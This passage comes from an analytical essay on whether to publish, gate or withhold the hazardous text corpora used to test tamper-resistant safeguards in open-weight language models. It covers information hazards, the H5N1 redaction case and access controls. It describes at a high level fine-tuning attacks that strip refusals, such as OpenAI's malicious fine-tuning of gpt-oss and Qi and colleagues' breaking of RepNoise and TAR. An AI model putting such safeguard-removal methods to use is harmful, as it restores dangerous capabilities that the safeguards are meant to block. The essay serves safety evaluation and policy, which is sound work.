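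That conclusion has two weaknesses. The first is that researchers can only report the checks they were able to make. Qi and colleagues tested TAR's biology safeguard, which had been released in a protected Llama model. TAR's chemistry safeguard relies on a private corpus, and none of the checks in the table examined it. The lack of reported failures in chemistry is therefore not evidence that the safeguard is strong. If RepNoise's data had been private, its test would still look sound, because no outsider could have compared the sets and found the overlap.

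Most of the safeguards tested so far have been easy to break. If a safeguard fails against cell biology or harmless text, the tester doesn't need anything more dangerous to show that it can be broken. But if it survives, the tester has learned much less, because an attacker with real hazardous papers might still succeed. As safeguards improve, more of them will survive attacks with mild text, and testers will need the dangerous text more.

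Filtered models may already have reached that point. O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance to 10,000 steps, the strongest result of any safeguard discussed so far. Neither TamperBench nor TamperTest included their models. A filtered model was trained on little hazardous material, so training it on unrelated text can't bring back knowledge it never had. A serious attempt to refute the claim has to use text that contains the missing knowledge. This is the best argument for giving outside testers a hazardous corpus.

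This argument doesn't quite justify giving the corpus to everyone, because Dahlgren and Muhamed were able to use the WMDP biology set in an outside test even though it is gated. Supporters of open release can reply that gating lets someone choose the testers. In biology, SecureBio has made that choice, and the groups behind SecureBio, WMDP and TAR overlap, so people close to a safeguard's makers may have a say in who gets the text needed to test it. SecureBio may not have turned any critics away, but outsiders can't easily check, and they wouldn't need to if the corpus were public.

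## The case for withholding hazardous text

Researchers who would keep hazardous text private worry about who would get it if it were published, though they don't usually dispute that open testing finds more faults. Only a small number of teams need an attack corpus to test safeguards, but publication makes it permanently available to everyone.

Researchers who withheld hazardous material have still published other parts of their work. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered documents but released their models. OpenAI published the results of attacks on its own open-weight model, but not the attacked model or all of the training data.

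### How public facts can be hazardous

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without being given the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to especially potent information, even if it is already public. All of these can lead to what Bostrom called an enemy hazard, in which an opponent becomes more dangerous by learning something.

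An attack corpus can contain data hazards if individual documents give dangerous details. But the WMDP biology papers were already public, so the main worry there is that collecting them draws attention to them. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm must search countless possible methods for one that works. Experts who gather the most relevant papers have done part of that search. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on the collection might not even have to read it.

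The same reasoning applies, more weakly, to the documents that O'Brien and colleagues withheld. Most came from a public collection of web text, so they mainly withheld which documents had been picked out. Their strongest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, which is much cruder than selection by experts.

The risk also depends on who the attackers are, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. A few highly skilled attackers would probably find public information themselves, so sharing it adds little risk. If there are many unskilled attackers, publicizing even easily found information can be risky, because some of them would never have found it. Lewis and colleagues also wrote that, to be high-risk, information must add significantly to what is already widely available. Deciding whether a collection of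 published papers does so requires evidence, which the definition of an attention hazard doesn't provide.

Publicity can do more harm than the original text. After researchers assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and published their methods, news coverage explained the implications. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) described this coverage as an efficient way to spread information that might be used to cause harm.

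Trying to keep information secret can draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own bioterrorism program. Announcing that a corpus is too dangerous to publish therefore also advertises it. Tamirisa and colleagues avoided most of this problem by disclosing little about their chemistry text.

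### Why release is permanent

Nobody can recall published text or a released model, and text is usually smaller and easier to copy. When the risk of publishing a corpus is uncertain, that is a reason to wait, since researchers can still publish it later if the danger turns out to be slight, though they can't run some checks on safeguards in the meantime.

The risk may also grow after release. Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to consider how hazardous information will be in the future, since a technique that is expensive today may soon be cheap. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, give the example of the 1918 influenza virus, whose genome is public. The potential for misuse has increased as more people have gained access to tools for making viruses. Smith and Sandbrink add that better computational methods can make existing data more useful to an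 attacker.

An attack corpus could become more dangerous as models improve. Someone could take text published in 2024 to test a 7-billion-parameter model and use it years later to train a much more capable open-weight model. But later models may already know most of what the corpus contains, in which case it would add little. A researcher deciding today whether to publish can't be sure which will happen.

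### Why independent authors release too often

Suppose several teams hold similar corpora, and publishing one would do slightly more harm than good. No team is selfish or biased, but each misjudges the balance a little, some in one direction and some in the other. The text becomes public if even one team wrongly concludes that release is worthwhile, so the most optimistic team in effect decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

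If each of *N* teams has a probability *p* of wrongly favoring release, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them releases is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

In one of their examples, the true value of acting is −1 and the teams' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single team would make the wrong choice about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one team does so is about 50% with four teams and 82% with ten.

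One remedy is for each team to demand stronger evidence before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for a version of the model where the true value is equally likely to be positive or negative. With two teams, each should act only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54. With four teams, the threshold rises to 1. Teams could also vote or follow a shared rule. After two studies raised fears about biological weapons in the early 2000s, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that people could easily misuse.

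For existing corpora, the problem is probably less severe than the model predicts. Many of the same people worked on WMDP and TAR, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Their corpora also differ, so withholding one can still be useful after another is released. But the argument will become stronger as more groups collect their own text, especially in chemistry, which has no shared corpus.

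Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a historical objection, that mavericks who ignored their peers have often done a great deal of good, and it is unclear whether the world would have been better off if they had deferred to the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were often too deferential for other reasons, so encouraging independent action helped to correct this.

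Researchers today seem to need less encouragement to publish. Lewis and colleagues note that universities seldom give tenure for papers a scientist decides not to publish, and that funders increasingly require data to be public. The unilateralist's curse would add to this pressure. But the groups with the most hazardous biology text have so far been cautious with it, so there is no sign yet of the excess releases that the curse predicts.

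### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to keep details out of a scientific publication involved H5N1, a bird flu virus. By 2011 the virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two teams altered it so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how influenza spreads. Ron Fouchier's team, in the Netherlands, submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, in the United States and Japan, submitted its paper to *Nature*.

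The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee, to review the papers. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the board had no legal power to prevent publication. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In an official statement included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and judged that the harm of full publication exceeded the benefits.

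In December 2011 the government passed the advice to the authors and journals and said it was working on a secure way to share the details with people who legitimately needed them. The following month the researchers suspended the most dangerous kinds of H5N1 experiment, initially for 60 days but eventually for about a year.

The plan to redact the papers failed within a few months. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 participants, who read both the full and the redacted versions. They concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system to share the details confidentially with laboratories around the world. Some added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts because the methods weren't new. From a public health perspective, the group preferred full publication, once the authorities had reviewed the safety of the work and explained it to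 the public.

The board met again in March to consider revised versions of the papers and new evidence. NSABB (2012) recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, again unanimously, and supported publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions by 12 votes to 6. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, and that knowledge of the mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse directly, and that the data would be of little use to existing surveillance.

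The government accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Kenneth Berns gave a more practical reason for the reversal, saying that redaction couldn't work because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency was willing to run one.

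Supporters of publication could argue that secrecy had proved impractical and would have kept useful information from the countries where the virus was circulating. Supporters of withholding could reply that the majority had changed its view of these papers but not of the principle. The board still said the authors should leave out any further information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air. It also unanimously called for better ways to share sensitive findings selectively. Lewis and colleagues write that the arguments on each side remain largely unresolved.

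Many people on both sides agreed that the review had come too late. By the time the board saw the papers, the experiments were finished and Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference. Later US policies therefore required agencies to assess such research before funding it. The equivalent for an attack corpus would be to decide who may have the text before anyone collects it.

The bird flu case is an imperfect guide to attack corpora, and some of the differences favor withholding while others favor publication. Restricting the H5N1 details was so difficult because they were useful to health laboratories in many countries. Far fewer people need an attack corpus, and no outbreak depends on their getting it quickly, so withholding one should be easier and do less harm. But unlike the two flu papers, the WMDP biology set contains no new discoveries. The board said it supported unrestricted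 publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause a significant and immediate risk. By that standard, the case for withholding a collection of published papers is weaker than the case for redacting the flu papers, which the board abandoned.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The most detailed example of selective disclosure in AI is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version of gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity before its release, a process they called malicious fine-tuning.

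In one threat model, the attacker has machine learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. Most academic tests of tamper resistance assume a much weaker attacker.

Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a high score. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, after which it refused almost nothing but kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public test questions (including those from WMDP), internal OpenAI datasets, AI-generated exercises and browsing tasks. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges.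 Much of this material consists of tasks that a program can score, unlike the document collections used as attack corpora elsewhere.

OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities rates a model High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged that o3, one of its closed models, was below this level. The attacked gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

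Wallace and colleagues compared the attacked gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the strongest in biology, but its lead was often small. It roughly tied with Kimi K2 on one test, and on another its difference from all three models was within the margin of error. The comparison probably overstates its lead, because nobody had fine-tuned the other models in the same way. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The attacked model scored below o3 and couldn't complete any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

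Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it, but it applies only to the models available in August 2025. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as having High biological capability. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach that level even if each added only a little.

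Wallace and colleagues considered whether their paper might help attackers. They concluded that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk because the paper gave only "high-level details" of the training. They did not release the attacked model. Their reasoning was about the procedure, but it applies even more strongly to the data. They say that assembling some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have, and publishing those datasets would remove that obstacle.

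Outsiders can therefore check only part of the study.

| Question | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Can fine-tuning remove gpt-oss's refusals? | Yes, with the public model and other data |
| How do the rival open-weight models score on public tests? | Yes |
| Would different training have made gpt-oss more dangerous? | Partly, but without OpenAI's training software or internal data |
| Did the attacked model get the scores reported? | No, because its weights are private |
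| Did it score below o3 in biology? | No, because the comparison used a private version of o3 that does not refuse |
| Was the internal training data any good? | No |

### Can secrecy hide a weak test?

The last row of the table is the most troubling for supporters of withholding. OpenAI's reassuring conclusion depends on its attack having been strong. If the training data was poor, the model would have gained little, and gpt-oss would have looked safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that a real attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI filtered out of the original training data. An outsider can't tell how much these limits mattered. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

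In one case from biology, secrecy delayed the discovery of a mistake. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known treatment. Without the sequence, few other groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacteria that produced the toxin, their tests contradicted both the claim about the antitoxins and the reported differences in the sequence. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can interfere with assessing a risk. This error made the toxin seem more dangerous than it was, but a hidden flaw in a safeguard test would be worse if it made a model seem safer than it is.

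Supporters of withholding reply that outsiders can check a test without the public seeing the text. The toxin case partly supports them, because only a few laboratories with samples were needed to correct the mistake. Similarly, OpenAI had SecureBio help run four more biology tests on gpt-oss before and after the attack. On average, the attacked model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The study has no equivalent figures for Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out too late for SecureBio's analysis.

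These tests are useful evidence of what the attacked model could do. They provide little evidence about whether a better attack would have made it more dangerous, because OpenAI had already chosen the data and done the training. Wallace and colleagues don't report that SecureBio examined the internal datasets or ran its own attack. Yet Qi and colleagues exposed the weaknesses of RepNoise and TAR by changing the attacks. To show that a private test was strong enough, an outside evaluator would need the original data and the freedom to change the attack.

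A confidential review could provide both. Along with the results, the developer could also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which Smith and Sandbrink suggest for data that researchers can't share. An evaluator who later received the data could then confirm that it was the same file. That would prevent a developer from quietly substituting a better corpus, but it wouldn't make the evaluator independent, and OpenAI itself chose SecureBio.

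## The case for access on request

Few people need an attack corpus, so its holder can consider each request and send the text to applicants who seem to be genuine researchers. Those applicants can then repeat the original attack and change it, which outsiders could not do with OpenAI's private data.

Supporters of this arrangement hope to deter people with less skill or commitment, who might download a file on impulse but would hesitate to give their names to a biosecurity organization. They don't expect a form to stop a determined expert. The holder also gets a list of recipients, which would help investigators if the text leaked. Li and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for models that run on a company's servers, in which the public would use an unlearned version and approved users would use the original.

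### The WMDP form and the Hugging Face listing

To request the WMDP biology papers from SecureBio, applicants fill in a Google form with their name, email address and any institutional affiliations, plus the name and affiliation of every collaborator who may see the papers. Academics must include their principal investigator, the senior researcher responsible for the project. People with no affiliation or collaborators can type "N/A". By submitting the form, applicants agree not to pass the papers to anyone else without permission. Anyone who has not received them within 24 hours is told to email a member of SecureBio's staff.

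A one-day turnaround is convenient for an honest researcher, but it leaves staff little time to contact a university or read an applicant's publications. Biohub, a research organization, warns on its *Request for Research Access* form that reviewing a scientist's request to use restricted keywords or genetic sequences on its platform may take up to 30 days. The opening page of SecureBio's form also doesn't request proof of identity or a description of the planned research. Staff could quickly confirm that a well-known researcher works at a particular laboratory, but they have almost nothing to check if an applicant gives an unfamiliar name and types "N/A" everywhere else. The form is therefore more useful for recording what applicants have promised than for verifying their identities.

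The set's listing on Hugging Face may offer a second route. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a guide for organizations that gate several datasets together, says that by default users get access as soon as they agree to share their contact information. An owner who chooses manual review has to approve each person. Either way, the owner can download a list of users and withdraw anyone's access later, but users keep any copies they have already downloaded.

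Because CAIS's collection page lists no terms, outsiders can't tell which setting applies to the biology set, if either does. Automatic approval with no extra questions would involve even less checking than SecureBio's form, because users would not have to name a supervisor or collaborators, while manual review could involve more. Both routes give successful applicants the complete text, so they can repeat the original attack exactly and try their own variations.

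### Stronger gates

A holder could vet institutions as well as individuals. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out such a system for AI models. Only organizations can apply, and the person applying must have a verifiable identity and the authority to act for the organization. The proposed research must fit the organization's mission. Applicants confirm that they have controls against misuse by their own staff and promise to report any misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at any time, which is a safeguard for a model OpenAI hosts but would be nearly useless for text that an organization had already downloaded.

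NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends stricter checks for more dangerous tools. It has four risk levels, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia. Users of the safest tools need no checks, while users of the riskiest may have to document their project and show that their institution will supervise it. The commentary, whose author sits on promotion committees, supports the idea but warns that these committees reward open releases and rarely credit managed ones. An academic laboratory would also have to keep paying to host the service. Both problems apply to a small team that has collected an attack corpus and would have to answer requests for it for years.

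Repositories of human genetic data have offered access on request for longer. The US National Institutes of Health uses committees of its own employees to screen requests, mainly to protect the privacy of the people who supplied the data. A committee can consider a project's purpose as well as the applicant's identity. But *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that decisions can take months, that scientists have complained that some seem arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. A researcher who wants to check a safeguard before companies start to rely on it could get the data too late.

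All these arrangements still require the holder to trust the people who receive a copy. A secure computing room, or trusted research environment, avoids this by keeping the data in one place. Approved researchers send in their code, run it on isolated computers and take away only results that staff have checked. OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States use this approach for health records. For the most hazardous biological data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar researchers from removing any model they trained on it.

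A tester could rerun an entire fine-tuning attack in such an environment and try different settings. However, nobody outside could examine the attacked model, and installing new software would require permission. Needing permission could be a nuisance, since Qi and colleagues made their attacks on RepNoise and TAR more reliable by switching to a different training program.

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that these environments are expensive, especially if they need enough computing power to train large AI models. Tests of tamper resistance need much less computing power. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues trained a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens. At roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, each attack took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single high-end AI chip can do in less than a day. Most of the money would go to security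 and to staff who check the results.

The strictest option is for a custodian to run the attack. A researcher would send the custodian a protected model and either a description of the attack or its code. The custodian would fine-tune the model on the hazardous text, measure its post-attack accuracy, return the scores and delete the attacked model. No holder of an attack corpus appears to offer this service, although health researchers already do something similar when they send code to a secure environment.

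Under this arrangement, outsiders could not read the text to check for problems such as the overlap that Qi and colleagues found between RepNoise's attack and test data. They could send a program to count duplicates, but only if they already suspected there might be some. They would also have to trust the custodian to run the test properly and report an embarrassing result. Some trusted research environments keep a public log of every job, and a custodian could do the same so that nobody could quietly drop a test that went badly.

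| Arrangement | What it mainly stops | Main cost | Can outsiders rerun the full test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's form | Anonymous and impulsive downloads | A little staff time | Yes |
| Automatic registration | Downloads without contact details | Almost none | Yes |
| Institutional vetting | False identities and unsupervised use | Paperwork; independent researchers may be excluded | Yes, if they receive the text |
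| Data-access committee | Projects without a good reason to use the data | Waits of up to several months | Yes, if they receive the text |
| Trusted research environment | Taking copies of the text | Secure computers and staff to check results | Yes, but the attacked model stays inside |
| Custodian-run attack | Any outside access to the text | Staff, computers and reliance on the custodian | Yes, but without seeing the text |

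### Grading biological data by risk

A holder has to decide which of these access controls each dataset needs. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Unrestricted |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with activity logs and download limits |
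| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, persist or avoid detection | For people with accredited identities, using hardware keys |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a trusted research environment |
| 4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance, in a trusted research environment |

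The proposal would probably leave the WMDP biology papers at level 0, because it covers only newly created data and its examples are laboratory measurements, protein structures and genetic sequences, not collections of articles. The restriction to new data reflects a reasonable judgment that access controls work best before information becomes public. Someone who wants to gate the WMDP set therefore can't cite the levels in support. The levels would be more relevant to tests on models of genetic sequences, such as Evo 2, where new laboratory data could serve as the attack corpus.

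Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data needed for a fine-tuning attack would make it safer to release models openly. A developer could then rely less on safeguards built into the model, because an attacker would have nothing suitable to train it on. That could work for unpublished experimental results, but not for published papers, which an attacker can collect without asking anyone.

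It may also be hard to assign data to the right level. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that nobody can identify in advance which data points to leave out to prevent risky predictions while preserving related useful ones. The main alternative is to exclude large amounts of data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume in their higher levels that models need measurements of how viruses behave, but they acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. They call for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure what the model can then do.

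Another objection is that controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that much of the early research on the virus might have fallen into level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 officials would have had to decide to do so before anyone knew how far the disease would spread. Attack corpora raise this problem far less, because designing a vaccine doesn't require one.

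The levels have less formal support than news coverage suggested. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers' endorsement at a conference was for the general idea of data controls, and the levels are a proposal for how to design those controls.

### How often researchers get data they request

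Other sciences have tried request-only sharing for years, with poor results. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined articles from January 2019 in 333 open-access journals. In 1,792 of them, the authors said they were willing to share their data. When Gabelica and colleagues wrote to these authors, 254 replied and 122 supplied the data.

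The success rate was therefore 6.8% among everyone who had promised data, but 48% among those who replied. Far more requests failed because nobody replied than because someone refused. *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023), a review of medical research, counts 102 successes among the 1,540 medical papers from the same study, also about 7%.

That result is toward the low end of the range Hamilton and colleagues found when they compared 12 studies of private data requests, where success rates ran from 0% to 37%. They estimate a rate of 21% for journals that require authors to share on request, but this comes from only three studies, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 47%. In *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, researchers followed the stated procedure for all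 five trials that offered data on request but could not make contact with any of the teams.

Authors in *Nature* and *Science* shared data on request more often. *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines* (Tedersoo, Küngas et al., 2021) describes requests for the data behind 310 papers whose main data were not fully available. The researchers obtained data in 39.4% of cases, after a median wait of 15 days, while 19.4% of authors declined and 41.3% never replied. Authors who had offered data on request supplied it 42.3% of the time, compared with 38.3% for those who had not, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

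These studies probably underestimate the chance of getting the WMDP papers. Of the authors who refused to give Tedersoo and colleagues their data, 29% said they had no time to look for it and 28% had lost it. SecureBio, by contrast, has a finished file and set up a form to distribute it. The papers also contain no private records that SecureBio would have to withhold. At least some outside testers, including Dahlgren and Muhamed, have worked with the set.

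Nobody has published how many people applied to SecureBio, how many it refused, or how long they waited. Researchers who never got the text would probably have no paper to write about it, so those who did get it are a biased sample of applicants. SecureBio could fill this gap by publishing these figures each year, without naming anyone.

### Where a gate can fail

An applicant can lie about who they are. Supporters of gated access can reply that simple checks would make this harder, such as sending the file only to an institutional email address or asking the principal investigator to confirm the request. These checks would not catch a dishonest person with a real university job. That risk may be acceptable for a collection of published papers, since the same person could find the papers alone, but it would be harder to accept for text containing unpublished experimental details.

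Stricter identity checks would also exclude some honest people. Independent researchers have no institution to vouch for them, and holders may be more suspicious of foreign applicants. Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen (2023), in *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, tested for bias by sending data requests from invented students to 1,634 scientists who had promised to share on request. Among recipients who opened an email from a student at an American university, a Chinese-sounding name reduced the chance of a reply by seven percentage points. The prestige of the university had no clear effect. The main results on whether scientists agreed to share were inconclusive, so the experiment is better evidence of bias in answering emails than in releasing data.

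As a partial remedy, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving applicants clear rules, a guaranteed deadline and an appeal to someone neutral. A custodian could also run attacks for people who don't qualify to receive the text. SecureBio's form takes an easier approach by letting people apply without an affiliation, but this also makes their identities hard to check.

Approved users may pass the text on, deliberately or by accident. Small risks add up, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the text, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. A holder who approves many requests should therefore expect the text to leak eventually. Supporters can fairly say that a later, less publicized leak is still better than immediate publication. The holder could also put a hidden mark in each copy to identify who leaked it. Bloomfield and colleagues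 caution that marks may not survive editing, and that someone might plant one to frame someone else. Marked copies of an attack corpus would also no longer match a single published checksum.

The rules are less clear for material derived from the text. Researchers routinely cut papers into passages, summarize them or turn them into questions and answers. SecureBio's stated rule bars recipients from distributing "the dataset", which may or may not cover a rewritten version. A model trained on the corpus during an attack is also a derivative, and someone could release it without sharing any of the original papers. The terms could solve part of this problem by listing the kinds of derivatives that need permission, including models. In a trusted research environment, staff could check derived material before it left.

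Changes to the corpus, such as any that CAIS made in its May 2025 update, are easier to deal with. A custodian can number each version, keep the old ones and publish a checksum for each, so that testers know which text they have. A single custodian can arguably do this better than many people sharing copies of a public file.

The most serious long-term risk is that the holder stops replying. Tedersoo and colleagues estimate that the chance of getting data on request falls by 5.9% a year after publication. At that rate, it would be a little over half its original level after ten years. A research organization may outlast one author's email address, but staff leave and projects lose their funding. The holder can reduce the risk by giving a copy to a permanent institution and letting a second custodian decide any request that goes unanswered for a month. Automatic approval on Hugging Face would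 avoid the problem with almost no effort, but nobody would vet the applicants.

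## The case for publishing a description or a harmless substitute

The holder of a gated corpus may have to answer access requests for years. Supporters of the fourth position would avoid this by withholding the text and publishing a careful description of it, a harmless substitute, or both. Anyone could use these without permission.

Supporters of this approach can point out that most readers of a paper on tamper resistance will never rerun the attack. They mainly want to know how strong it was, how it compares with others, and whether the data distorted the result. A description with a few numbers and plain facts can cover much of this, and an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a corpus has 150 million tokens. People who do want to run an attack can use the substitute to check that the software works and that the safeguard survives training on mild text.

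### What a description should contain

A useful description covers both the corpus and the way the testers used it.

| Item | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Types of source | Whether the text resembles what an attacker would choose |
| Publication dates | Whether the model could have read the text in its original training |
| Number of documents | Whether the corpus holds whole papers or fragments, given its total length |
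| Number of tokens, and the tokenizer | How large the corpus is compared with others |
| Share of duplicates | How much distinct text there is |
| Overlap with the test questions | Whether the model could have learned the answers from the corpus |
| Passage length, batch size and steps | How much text the attack used |
| Epochs | How often the model saw each passage |
| Random seed | Which passages the model saw, and in what order |
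| Cryptographic hash | Whether a file obtained later is the same one |

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can give different counts for the same file, so a token count without the tokenizer's name is only approximate. Document dates help to separate recovered knowledge from new learning. If every document appeared after the model's original training, the model can't have read any of them before, although new papers often repeat old facts.

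Overlap with the test questions is harder to measure. Searching for shared phrases will miss most of it, because question writers usually put facts in their own words. A better measure is how many of the questions someone could answer from the corpus alone. The corpus holder has to measure this, since outsiders have only the questions.

A description can also give away too much. Li and colleagues published the search terms for their cybersecurity forget set, the instructions for the language model that rated the passages, and the minimum rating. Someone could use these to build a similar collection, but this hardly matters when the set itself is public. For the gated biology set, they sensibly gave less detail, stating only the general source and that the set includes the papers behind the questions. Broad categories and totals are fairly safe to publish for a gated corpus, but search terms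 and lists of titles would reveal the selection that the gate is meant to protect.

### What conferences and reporting standards ask for

Researchers can publish a paper about data they don't release, as long as they explain why. The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) encourages researchers who introduce a new dataset to link to it, store it in a long-term repository, give it a permanent identifier, and describe its license and any access restrictions. Those who can't follow these guidelines are supposed to include a justification. NeurIPS also rejects papers that leave out its checklist on reproducibility, transparency and ethics.

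The NeurIPS code of ethics calls for enough information to reproduce the results and recommends stronger protection for more sensitive data, but it has no rule for settling a conflict between the two. Authors can send reviewers up to 100 megabytes of code and data in confidence, which might suit a small corpus. The WMDP biology set, with well over 100 million words, would probably be too large even when compressed, and sending hazardous text to volunteer reviewers would create security problems. All required materials for the 2026 datasets track were due by the paper deadline in May, so anyone submitting a gated corpus presumably had to arrange access before then.

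Limited access does not seem to prevent publication. O'Brien and colleagues presented *Deep Ignorance* at ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, although they withheld the filtered documents and attacked their models with gated text. But a paper can satisfy the NeurIPS guidelines and still tell readers little about an attack, because the guidelines don't specifically require token counts, overlap with test questions or a hash.

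Standards for AI safety tests cover more of the method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, which developers can use as a checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with that standard and argues that fuller reporting would let more experts suggest improvements. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, recommends documenting the metrics, datasets and protocols. These standards are for evaluations in general, so a standard for attack corpora would need extra items, such as the number of training epochs.

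AI developers have been more cautious about biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), a brief from an industry group, divides information about biological safety evaluations into three levels. Developers would publish their general methods, main findings and limitations, and an example question with any dangerous details removed. They would share detailed methods only with trusted experts. They would share training data and private datasets only with the few parties who need them to manage the risk, such as evaluators or government agencies.

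An attack corpus clearly belongs in the most private level. A description of one is harder to place, because fine-tuning counts as a model enhancement, and the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted disagreed about how much to publish on enhancements. The brief suggests that developers might publish how much effort was involved, such as the number of hours. Token and step counts are the same kind of information and seem no more dangerous.

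The brief also reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders need more detail to check such a claim, and that detail should be less dangerous to share. A claim that a safeguard resists tampering is similar, since it means an attacker can't restore the capability within a stated budget. The argument is weaker if the claim is false, because a detailed account of the test could then help someone break the safeguard.

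### Checking one corpus from two papers

Two papers already give enough numbers to show how a description can be checked. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP biology forget set for two epochs and 305 million tokens. Each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. If every passage was full length:

tokens per epoch = 305 million ÷ 2 = 152.5 million

tokens per step = 16 × 2,048 = 32,768

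number of steps = 305 million ÷ 32,768 ≈ 9,300

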